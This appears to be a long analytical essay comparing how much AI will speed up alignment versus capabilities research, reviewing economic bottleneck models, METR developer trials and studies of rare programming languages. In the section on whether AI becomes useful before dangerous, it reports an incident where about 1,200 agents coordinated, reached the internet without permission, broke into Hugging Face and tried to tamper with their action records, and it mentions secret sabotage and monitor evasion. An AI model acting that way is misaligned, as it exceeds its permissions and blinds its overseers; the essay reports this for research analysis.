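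Economists express this as an elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 2 means that when computing power becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, companies use about 2% more of it per researcher. If the elasticity is above 1, labour can largely replace computing power, so a large increase in AI labour keeps producing progress. If it is below 1, extra labour achieves less and less unless computing power grows too.

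Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of their model. When they counted raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58. But researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest current models, which become more expensive as the models grow. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many such experiments a company could afford, the elasticity was about zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

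They could not tell which version was right because they had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and no direct figures for the computing power used for research. They assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption could especially distort the second version, because it more or less fixes the number of large experiments in advance.

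Much depends on whether results from small experiments hold in large models. Chan, Winter and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models and may get better at it, but small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales.

This is a problem for the argument that alignment will gain more. If small experiments are informative, capabilities researchers can use them too and will spend less time waiting. If they aren't, alignment researchers who work on small models may learn little about the large models they want to make safe. Alignment still has an advantage where researchers can test a large model that somebody else has already trained, because they only have to run it.

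AI labour also uses computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the computing power for running AI researchers as a possible bottleneck, separate from the computing power for experiments, along with training, data and human labour. A company that runs thousands of alignment agents has fewer chips left for everything else. If it would rather use those chips for capabilities, alignment researchers may have to wait too, however small their experiments are.

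### Jones's model of when a field gains

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), by the Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones, gives a more general way to estimate how much AI will speed up a field. In the paper, the gain depends on the share of research tasks AI can do, how productive it is at them per dollar, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

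The last of these, the strength of bottlenecks, determines how to average performance across tasks. Suppose a project has two equally important tasks, each with a productivity of 1, and AI makes one of them infinitely productive. With an ordinary average, the project's productivity also becomes infinite. With a harmonic average, which gives more weight to less productive tasks, it only doubles. Jones writes the strength of bottlenecks as θ, where 1 gives the ordinary average, −1 gives the harmonic average, and lower values mean stronger bottlenecks. An earlier study that Jones co-wrote estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields from the makeup of their research teams, and the median estimate was about −1.

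Let s be the share of research spending that goes on tasks AI does, and suppose AI becomes λ times more productive at those tasks. Jones finds that progress speeds up by

η = [(1 − s) + s × λ^(−b)]^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

With the strongest possible bottlenecks, b is 1, and this formula becomes the one for total speedup in the first section, with 1 − s in place of n and λ in place of k. With θ = −1, b is ½ and the speedups are larger, because researchers can partly make up for a slow task by moving money to it from tasks that AI has made cheap. If we treat the invented shares of time as shares of spending, a tenfold improvement gives alignment a speedup of 2.9. Capabilities research gets 2.3 if it has to wait for computing power and 4.9 if it doesn't. Weaker bottlenecks therefore increase the speedups in both fields without changing their order.

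The share of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. Jones considers a field where machines already do half the tasks and account for a third of spending, with θ = −1. If AI takes over a quarter of the tasks people still do, progress can become at most four times faster, even if AI does its share infinitely well. If it takes over 90% of them, the limit is 225 times.

Jones expects the largest gains in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design, and smaller gains in fields that depend on experiments, such as drug development and particle physics. Alignment theory is almost all thinking, so on this view it could gain more than pre-training research, which depends on expensive experiments. This would happen only if AI could take over most of the thinking, which the pessimists doubt.

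Jones was also a lead author of Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), which analysed 207,000 research sessions. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), the study's economic model suggests that today's AI could multiply output by 1.96 in computing and 1.41 in chemistry if every researcher adopted it. AI that could do everything except physical work would multiply output by 15 to 16 in the most computational fields, but by only three to four in laboratory sciences, where researchers spend about 40% of their time on physical tasks.

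These gains are calculated from a model, and nobody has observed them. The calculations also can't distinguish alignment from capabilities research, since both belong to computing. The model doesn't fully count the cost of equipment, so it may understate the delay that matters most for capabilities research.

### Growing backlogs of untested ideas

A survey of scientists gives some idea of what happens when AI speeds up only part of research. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said on average that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. They mostly put that time back into research. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

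Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% of the scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years, such as running experiments or collecting data. Of those who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of the saved time checking AI output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. A scientist who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking still gains more than five. The figures are the scientists' own estimates, and frequent AI users may be overrepresented because the survey recruited participants through online panels.

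Checking may take longer in more expert work. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request needed more scientific expertise.

AI research avoids the worst of these delays because it doesn't require growing cells or building telescopes. Codreanu, interviewed in Gamble (2026), *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, said that computational fields can test ideas entirely on a computer, but still need computing power, good data and good benchmarks.

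Capabilities researchers are more likely to run short of computing power, while alignment researchers are more likely to run short of good benchmarks. When agents propose a hundred changes to pre-training, researchers have to wait for chips to test them, whereas a hundred arguments that a model is safe have to wait for somebody able to judge them. A company with enough money can rent more chips, though new ones take years to arrive once the existing supply runs out. It can't easily hire people who reliably recognise a good safety argument, and there may be none to hire. Backlogs therefore probably hurt capabilities research more than alignment experiments that come with a score, but hurt conceptual alignment research most of all.

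According to Gamble, about half of the scientists surveyed said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. If alignment researchers respond similarly, they may do many more experiments on problems that are easy to measure while putting off conceptual problems.

### Shorter tasks and useful mediocre work

Wehner's forecast gave alignment and capabilities research nearly the same score for how short their tasks are. The reader who expected capabilities researchers to get slower feedback as models improve replied that this slowdown will give alignment research the advantage, because many alignment researchers will still learn from tests that take minutes or hours.

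The reader's example was a test in which people give a model real power and see whether it turns against them. Griffin considers this test too dangerous to run, and it would also take a very long time. But alignment researchers already rely on substitutes, many of which are quick. For example, they might give the model a staged chance to misbehave and see what it does.

Another commenter suspected that alignment researchers have more easy discoveries left. The first reader meant that alignment work itself tends to split into shorter tasks, which is a stronger claim, but hesitated to call this tendency inherent.

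Griffin drew the opposite conclusion from the lack of the same test, but the two views are compatible. Quick substitutes for that test let researchers run more experiments each week, but they may learn less from each one about what a very capable model would do. Short tasks would then increase the number of experiments more than they increased progress.

Alignment researchers can also use work that isn't very good. In AI control, they need many examples of a model trying to slip a hidden flaw into a program to test whether a monitor catches it, and even clumsy attempts are useful. By contrast, a hundred mediocre ideas for improving pre-training would be of little use. Wehner agreed that this favours AI control and tests for dangerous capabilities, but it also favours producing training data, which is capabilities research. Wehner did not think it changed the forecast.

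### Whether AI becomes useful before it becomes dangerous

These arguments all assume that AI can greatly speed up alignment research before it becomes too dangerous to use. Thomas Kwa, a safety researcher, thinks current evidence supports this assumption because models are improving at skills such as programming and mathematics faster than they are becoming misaligned or better at secret sabotage. In Kwa's view, misalignment and skill at sabotage would both have to jump suddenly for AI to become seriously dangerous before it doubled the speed of research. Kwa also notes that nobody has found a law by which misalignment predictably grows with capability.

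Kwa was less sure about research taste, which lacked good tests, and said that alignment tests were poor too. Models might also stop reasoning in readable text, which would make them harder to monitor. Kwa would reconsider if research taste stopped improving while misbehaviour became more frequent or more serious.

The researcher who raised the objection expects AI to be dangerous before it speeds up alignment research much. Today's models are not very dangerous, but they also can't double the speed of the most important alignment research, so they are weak evidence about a model that could. Kwa's answer relies on the trend continuing, and the objection is that it might not.

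Some later events fit Kwa's view. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace, and no catastrophe has followed. But the doubling was in capabilities progress, and the kind of alignment research the objector had in mind may need a more capable model.

Misbehaviour has also become more serious. Chan, Winter and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They then tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Research taste does not seem to have stalled, though. The same paper cites work in which AI systems were sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed.

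## What trials with software developers found on familiar and unfamiliar work

The arguments so far depend on guesses about how much AI helps with different kinds of work. For programming, researchers have measured this in randomised trials, which randomly choose who may use AI, or for which tasks. Random assignment should make the tasks done with AI about as hard as the others, so AI probably explains any large difference in how long they take.

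These trials are most informative about work that is new to the person doing it. They suggest that AI helps more with this work than with familiar work. The claim that AI struggles with novelty is usually about work that is rare in training data or new to the world, so these results don't contradict it.

### METR's early-2025 trial

METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The developers worked on open-source repositories, which are collections of code that anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, they had contributed to the same repository for five years. The repositories averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions.

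The developers listed 246 tasks they already wanted to do, including bug fixes and new features. METR asked them to split up any task that would take more than two hours. For each task, the developers forecast how long it would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

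Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%, and even afterwards they thought it had saved them 20%. Outside experts had predicted larger savings, 39% among economists and 38% among machine-learning researchers.

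The 19% slowdown is adjusted for task difficulty. By chance, the tasks done with AI were slightly harder, so a simple comparison of average times would give a slowdown of 34%. Becker and colleagues corrected for this using the developers' forecasts of how long each task would take without AI. These forecasts were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, although the same developers were wrong about how AI would affect their speed.

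Developers could ignore AI whenever it seemed unhelpful, so they would have lost little time if they had judged its usefulness correctly. Becker and colleagues think over-optimism led the developers to use it too much. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the Cursor agent's suggestions. In screen recordings of tasks with AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it.

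Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement over a developer's first 50 hours with it. The one developer with more than 50 hours of practice seemed to work faster with AI. After publication, another developer reported having had more than 100 hours of practice, and AI had slowed that developer down. With both included, the estimated effect for well-practised users is about zero.

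The tools of early 2025 are long out of date, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about AI today. The differences between tasks are more useful here.

### More slowdown on familiar tasks

AI slowed the developers down less when the work was less familiar. For the second half of the tasks, they rated their experience with that type of work from 1 (never done it) to 5 (expert). AI slowed them down more on tasks they rated 4 or 5 than on tasks they rated 3 or below. It also slowed them down more when they needed little documentation or other reference material.

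Becker and colleagues call this moderate evidence, and the trial was too small to compare groups of tasks reliably. The developers' comments are consistent with this finding. One had never used Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a programmer records a change, and estimated that the task would have taken three more hours without AI. Another said that in a specialised part of the code with a dedicated maintainer, "there is no way agent mode can do better than me".

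This can happen even if AI is no better at unfamiliar tasks, because people are slower at them. Suppose a task takes 40 minutes with AI, including the time to write instructions and check the result. An expert who could do it alone in 30 minutes loses time by using AI, while a newcomer who would need two hours finishes in a third of the time. If the task is also rare in training data, the AI makes more mistakes, and correcting them might raise the time with AI to 100 minutes. The table shows the uplift in each case, using these invented times.

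| Person | Time without AI | Uplift if the task is common in training data (40 minutes with AI) | Uplift if it is rare (100 minutes with AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 30 minutes | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| Newcomer | 120 minutes | 3.0 | 1.2 |

AI gives more uplift when the work is new to the person, and less when similar work is rare in the training data. Both effects would apply to a newcomer to a field with little published work, and the net result could go either way. The table also overstates the benefit to newcomers, who may take longer than experts to notice the AI's mistakes, or miss them entirely.

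### Earlier trials that found gains

Earlier trials had mostly found that AI helped. In one by Peng and colleagues, developers with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as they type, finished a JavaScript task 55.8% faster than developers without it. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, gives an interval of 21% to 89% for this result.

The task was to write a very basic web server that passed a set of tests. Becker and colleagues point out that this task probably resembles a lot of training data, and that it didn't require fitting code into an existing project.

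In trials by Cui and colleagues with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, those with AI completed 26% more tasks. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), junior developers made most of the gains, while senior developers who knew their code well sped up little or not at all. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) also reports larger gains among developers who had joined their company recently.

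Becker and colleagues think familiarity helps explain why their result was so different. They didn't test this directly, since none of their developers was new to a repository. They argue by analogy that if AI helps less on familiar tasks, it should also help less in familiar repositories. But junior developers differ from senior ones in general skill as well as in how well they know the code. The outcome in the company trials was also less reliable, because developers can complete more tasks by dividing the same work into smaller pieces.

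*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) complicates the pattern. Robotics engineers worked with and without an AI agent on two days set aside for the study. Work with the agent was at least as good as unaided work on both days for only one task, which required highly repetitive code for robot movements that the engineers already understood. The engineers' inexperience with agents was a major factor in the poor results on the other tasks. Still, a familiar task can suit AI well if it is tedious to do by hand and easy to describe.

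### What the AI didn't know

One participant in METR's early-2025 trial maintains jsdom, a project that reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript. Over about a month of weekends, the maintainer did nine tasks with AI and ten without.

The agent often failed to follow the project's conventions, even with many examples in neighbouring files. When it wrote tests for known bugs, it left out the links to the bug reports and tested things that nobody had reported. After the maintainer refined the instructions, the agent could write three or four tests in a row that needed no changes, but it always went wrong again eventually. The maintainer thought these faults would hardly have mattered in a small new project.

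The models also did badly at turning published web standards into code. They tended to reproduce older versions from their training data instead of working from the current one. For example, older kinds of rule in CSS, the language that controls how web pages look, each have a numbered constant, but newer kinds do not. Gemini kept adding a constant with an invented number for one of the newer kinds, and its replies defended the addition when the maintainer objected. The training data contained plenty about web standards, but the outdated material led to errors.

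The maintainer can't tell how much time AI added overall. One task with AI took more than four hours instead of the expected 30 minutes, but it might have taken longer without AI. Some forecasts for tasks without AI were also badly wrong.

Other participants described knowledge that nobody had written down. One knew that a line of code had to stay because of an odd case in older data, but the model had no access to that information. In a mature repository, the tasks a developer knows best may also be the ones that depend most on such knowledge. On those tasks, the developer would be fast without AI and the AI would make more mistakes, so METR's familiarity ratings can't separate the two effects. This also explains how Liang could class these tasks as novel when they were routine for the developers.

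Some of the projects' requirements were also hard to test. In METR's *Research Update*, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two of the trial's repositories without human help. It passed all of the original developers' tests in 38% of attempts, but when METR reviewed 15 of its results by hand, none was ready to use. They commonly had missing documentation, too few tests and code that was hard to maintain. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix the results that passed the tests, compared with 1.3 hours for a developer to do an average task from scratch. These estimates are rough, and only four of the 15 results had passed, but they suggest that AI can lose much of its value on a familiar task if the automatic tests cover only part of what the project requires.

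### The later trial and the tasks it missed

METR began another trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reports data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part before, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. The table gives the results of both trials. An uplift above 1 means AI helped.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval | Uplift |
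|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Later trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Later trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both later intervals include zero, so neither result alone rules out that AI made no difference. If AI helps most in small, new projects, the new developers should have gained more than the returning ones, but the estimated gain was larger for the returning developers. This is not strong evidence against the idea, because the intervals overlap too much and the two groups differed in more than their projects.

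METR considers the results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers choosier.

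An invented example shows how much uplift a trial can miss in this way. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take an hour each with or without AI, and two take 20 hours each without AI and two hours each with it. All ten take 48 hours without AI and 12 with it, so AI makes the developer four times faster. If the developer submits only the eight short tasks, the trial finds no uplift. Even with all ten, METR's method would give an uplift of only about 1.6, because it counts a short task as much as a long one.

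Other problems were less serious. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low and that AI was helping developers more by early 2026 than a year before. But it considers the data only very weak evidence of how much more.

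Withholding tasks from the experiment hides large gains only if developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up. They may not be able to, since developers in the early-2025 trial badly misjudged AI's effect on average. TFD (2026), an independent writer, tested this with METR's published data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. AI saved 12% of the time on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, 5% on the rest, and 6% across all tasks. Developers therefore seem to have some ability to predict where AI will help, though much less than they might have hoped.

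TFD gave no confidence intervals and chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it showed a larger difference. TFD tried to allow for the missing data by assuming that half the tasks and half the developers were missing, and that those had gained about as much as the best cases in the sample. This raised the estimated saving to about 20%, but TFD offers that figure only as an illustration.

The predicted time saving is also a poor guide to whether a task is unfamiliar. AI can save an hour only on a task that would take more than an hour by hand, so TFD's division partly separates long tasks from short ones. A long task may be either new to the developer or familiar. METR hasn't said which kind developers tended to withhold, so the later trial can't confirm that AI helps more on unfamiliar work.

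### Three ways to measure uplift

People also change what they work on once they have AI, so METR distinguishes three measures of uplift. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster people do the tasks they would have chosen without AI. Uplift on new tasks is how much faster they do the tasks they choose once AI is available. A "new" task in this sense can be routine. Uplift in value is how much AI increases the amount of useful work they get done, allowing for the change in tasks.

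In METR's example, a software engineer works eight hours a day. Without AI, the engineer spends an hour on each of four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a program). AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't help with documents. The engineer still spends half the day on each kind of work, so they now write four documents and eight pull requests.

| Measure | Work counted | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Uplift |
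|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 8 | 6 | +33% |
| New tasks | 4 documents, 8 pull requests | 12 | 8 | +50% |

The uplift in value lies between these figures, at a point that depends on how well extra pull requests make up for a lack of documents. If the value of the day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%.

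The gaps between the measures widen as AI improves. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, uplift is 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks. METR's ordering depends on people knowing how much AI helps with each task and dividing their time sensibly. The developers in the early-2025 trial didn't know how much AI helped, so the order could be different in practice.

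Many striking reports of productivity gains from AI concern new tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated how long engineers working on OpenAI's Codex would have needed to produce their output without AI. It treats the estimate as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different. METR uses "Cadillac tasks" to mean low-value work that people do only because AI has made it easy.

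AI's effect on alignment and capabilities research is best compared by how much it increases the value of the work, because alignment researchers could run many more experiments without learning much more about whether a model is safe.

### Newer data on types of work

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI helped them. The median answer was a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in value, depending on how the question was worded. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew how much developers had overestimated AI's help in the early-2025 trial. The survey included 71 researchers and 87 software engineers, but METR did not report separate gains for familiar and unfamiliar work.

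Such answers may well be too high. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, found that studies report benefits more often when they rely on people's impressions than when they measure performance objectively.

Kwa (2026) tried to estimate Anthropic researchers' uplift from AI using the amount of code they produce. Anthropic had reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the other half. Under these assumptions, a standard economic model gives an uplift of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

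Kwa also considered the possibility that AI helps less with high-stakes code. If researchers had divided their coding time equally, AI might make them 23 times faster at low-stakes code and 2.8 times faster at high-stakes code, for an overall uplift of 2.5. Kwa assumed this difference rather than measuring it. The estimate would also fall to around 2 if AI needs nearly twice as many lines as a person for the same job.

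In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, quoted by Kwa, Anthropic describes the acceleration as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". This fits the pessimists' expectation that AI helps less with judgment, but Anthropic has not published how it reached that conclusion. As Lorica notes, METR's later finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled also relied largely on tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

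METR has since tried a design that prevents participants from withholding tasks. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), everyone had eight hours to speed up the same program, which fine-tuned a model (trained an already trained model further). METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

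This pilot helps to separate the effect of better models from the effect of easier tasks. *Vibe Coding* had found no study that compared different generations of models while keeping developers' experience and task difficulty constant. But METR compared two AI models with each other, so the result doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI. The task was also capabilities research with an easily measured goal, where both sides of the debate expect AI to do well.

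### How AI may change which questions people choose

Some developers in METR's later trial said they had started choosing tasks that suited AI, and scientists might choose research questions the same way. *A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) uses an economic model to show how AI could make research less or more novel, depending on how capable the AI is.

In the model, questions lie along a line, and neighbouring questions tend to have similar answers. A question's novelty is its distance from the nearest question already answered. For example, if researchers know what a drug does at doses of 10 and 50 milligrams, they can make a reasonable guess about 30 milligrams but not about 100.

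People who use research to make decisions have to guess the answers that lie between known ones. If two known answers are a distance X apart, the uncertainty of a guess at distance d from one of them, measured as its variance, is d(X − d)/X. With X = 4, the variance is 0.75 one unit from either end and 1 in the middle. Scientists are rewarded for improving these decisions. Answering a question farther from known answers may help more, but it takes more work and is more likely to fail.

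Gans assumes that AI gives decision-makers perfect answers within a certain range of existing knowledge and is no use beyond it. Scientists then have a reason to choose questions whose answers make AI more useful to decision-makers. Suppose, with invented distances, that a scientist without AI would choose a question five units away from existing knowledge. If AI has a range of one unit, the scientist ignores it. If it has a range of four, the scientist may choose a question only four units away, because AI can then fill the whole gap. If it has a range of eight, the scientist can choose one eight units away. This is the pattern Gans derives, in which moderately capable AI makes research less novel and very capable AI makes it more novel.

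Less novel research isn't necessarily worse in this model, because scientists give up some novelty to produce results that lead to better decisions when combined with AI. Only the decision-makers use AI, so the model leaves out any help it gives scientists. The model also assumes that AI can fill gaps in knowledge but not extend it, which was more plausible in early 2025 than it is now.

About half of the scientists in the survey said AI encouraged safer projects, which is consistent with Gans's middle case, though those scientists were using AI in their own research. Alignment researchers might also shift toward safer projects. None of the trials would detect that shift, because they measure how quickly people do tasks after choosing them.

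### Alignment researchers and capabilities researchers

None of these trials compared alignment researchers with capabilities researchers. The results suggest that AI could help people in either field when they use an unfamiliar tool or read unfamiliar code. They don't show which field has more of that work, or how much AI helps with the rest.

Researchers could adapt METR's fixed-task design to compare alignment and capabilities research by having people from each field do typical tasks with and without AI. The results would be harder to judge on fuzzy tasks, such as writing an argument that a model is safe. A trial that left these tasks out would measure uplift only on the parts of alignment research that most resemble capabilities research.

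## Whether thin training data lowers AI performance, and how thin it is for alignment

Alignment is a young field, so language models have trained on far less text about it than about web programming, for example. Alignment researchers might therefore get less help from AI than capabilities researchers do, even on tasks whose results are easy to check. Training data had little effect on Wehner's forecast, but mainly because Wehner gave it a low weight. Tests on rare programming languages and new software libraries give better evidence. Models do very badly on the rarest languages when they must answer from memory, but the strongest agents recover most of the loss once they can run code.

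### Why frequency matters

During training, a language model predicts text, and each mistake leads to small adjustments in its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A subject that rarely appears in the text causes few adjustments, and training on other subjects can undo them.

Early studies found that models did much worse on material that was rare in their training data. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), Razeghi, Logan and colleagues gave GPT-style models arithmetic and unit-conversion problems and counted how often the terms in each problem appeared in the training data. In some cases, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most frequent tenth of terms than for the least frequent tenth, although the rules of arithmetic are the same for every number. For factual questions, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail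 Knowledge* (2022) found that accuracy depended on how many training documents covered the subject. Letting a model look up relevant documents weakened this dependence. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) found that models did much better on the common version of each of seven tasks than on the rare version.

The effect became harder to detect as models improved. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) tested OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers. o1 scored 100% on the common version of an acronym task and 99.9% on the rare version. But on harder examples of a cipher task, it still did better with the common cipher.

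Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, explain why size helps. In their simplified model, each task consists of features that a network can learn. The value of learning a feature is

u = π × λ

where π is how often the task appears in the data and λ is how much the feature reduces the error when it does. A network with room for N features ends up with the N most valuable ones.

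Suppose, with invented figures, that a common task makes up 99% of the data and a rare one 1%. For each task, the first feature has a λ of 1, the second 1/4, the third 1/9, and so on. The rare task's first feature is worth 0.01, which is less than the common task's ninth feature (0.99/81, or about 0.012) but more than its tenth (0.0099). A network with room for nine features therefore learns nothing about the rare task, however long it trains. It needs room for ten to learn the rare task's first feature, and 21 to learn its second.

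Huang and colleagues also found that small networks briefly pick up a rare task and then lose it while training on common ones, but larger networks retain it until the next example. They confirmed the pattern by adding new tasks to the training data of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, where only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks. Rarity should therefore reduce performance less as models grow, though these experiments don't show how rare a subject today's much larger models can learn.

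### Rare programming languages without running code

Researchers can measure the effect of thin training data by setting the same problem in different programming languages. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, translated 227 hard problems into nine languages and asked models to write a function for each. The table gives the results for six of the languages.

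| Language | Public repositories on GitHub | Solved by o3-mini | Solved by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 89% | 78% |
| Lua | 517,000 | 69% | 65% |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 84% | 54% |
| Racket | 22,200 | 52% | 32% |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| MoonBit | 400 | 1.1% | 0.9% |

Scores fall much more slowly than the amount of code. o3-mini solved more than half of the problems in Racket, which has about a thousandth as many repositories as Python. It also did better in Haskell than in Lua, which has three times as many repositories. Scores collapse only for Gleam and MoonBit, which were nearly absent from the training data. Before March 2024, GitHub had 560 Gleam repositories and seven MoonBit ones, and the training data for both models stops in October 2023. Most failures in these two languages were syntax errors, so the code often failed before its logic could be tested.

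Giagnorio and colleagues then tried to teach models the two languages. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 Coder, an open model that solved 71% of the same problems in Python:

| Help given | Gleam | MoonBit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Relevant documentation in the prompt | 0.9% | 7.1% |
| Five similar examples in the prompt | 1.3% | 5.8% |
| Fine-tuning on documented functions | 3.0% | 10.9% |
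| Further pre-training on all available code and documentation | 12.5% | 25.9% |
| The same, with instruction-following restored | 26.1% | 32.6% |

Documentation closed about 1% of the gap with Python in Gleam and 9% in MoonBit, while the best training method closed 37% and 46%. For the last row, Giagnorio and colleagues trained the raw version of the model, then added the difference in parameters between the raw version and the instruction-following version.

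All this further training used only 28 million tokens (fragments of words or code) for Gleam and 14 million for MoonBit. *Agnostics* (2025) describes a method that needs even fewer examples. The model learns by reinforcement, based on whether its programs produce the right output. The method works only for tasks whose outputs a computer can check.

Newer models also did poorly when they had to work mainly from documentation. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested models on 80 short problems in five programming languages designed to be awkward. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands, and Whitespace code consists of spaces, tabs and line breaks. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than about 11% in the awkward languages, even with full documentation in the prompt. Adding three worked examples raised scores by less than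 one percentage point on average.

### What changes when agents can run code

Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave the same problems to agents. An agent could edit files, keep them from one problem to the next, and run its programs as often as it liked before submitting an answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 took part in both studies:

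| Language | Documentation only | Up to five rounds of feedback | Working as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2.5% | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Befunge-98 | 2.5% | 11.2% | 100% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 2.5% | 100% |

The strongest agents often avoided writing the rare language directly. On one Brainfuck problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote the Brainfuck program itself, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated the Brainfuck code, and that code passed every test. This way, the agent could keep track of variables and reuse functions in Python, where it had plenty of training.

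When Sharma and colleagues banned generators, the number of Brainfuck problems solved out of 80 fell from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4 and from 64 to 27 for Opus 4.6. But GPT-5.4 had solved only five with limited feedback, so running code freely helped a good deal even without generators.

Weaker agents gained much less. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 25% across the four languages, while Opus 4.6 averaged 87%. The two are only about six points apart on SWE-bench Verified, a test of bug fixing in popular Python projects. Written advice to use generators barely helped the weaker agents. With working helper code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from solving 12 Brainfuck problems to 64, but Haiku only went from 4 to 7. Uplift measured on familiar work with a weak model may therefore poorly predict uplift on unfamiliar work.

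These languages are hard to use as well as rare, and that difficulty accounts for part of the loss in performance. GitHub has 125 repositories tagged with Whitespace and 2,028 tagged with Brainfuck, yet Haiku solved 81% of the problems in Whitespace and 5% in Brainfuck. Sharma and colleagues couldn't inspect the models' training data, so they don't claim that the models had never seen the languages.

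### Unfamiliar libraries

Researchers more often meet an unfamiliar library (a collection of ready-made functions) in a programming language they know. *To See is Not to Master* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on two recent Python libraries. Giving DeepSeek-V3 exact descriptions of every function it needed raised its score on one library only from 30% to 39%. Models left out functions they needed or called them incorrectly. One smaller model passed raw data to a function whose description required the data to be converted first. Training the models on automatically filtered examples they had generated themselves raised scores by 14 to 32 points.

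Agents that can read a library's source code seem to need less help from documentation. *Code-QA-Bench* (2026) tested models on questions about well-known Python libraries. The models scored 0.56 to 0.68 from memory, and access to the code raised the average by 0.23. Documentation added another 0.07, even though the questions were designed to require it. In *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026), agents that could read the code resolved 33 of 58 software issues without extra documentation and 29 or 30 with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

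Alignment researchers who publish their code therefore give an agent much of what it needs to reuse their methods. If the agent can open and run an interpretability library's files, it matters less whether the model learned that library in training.

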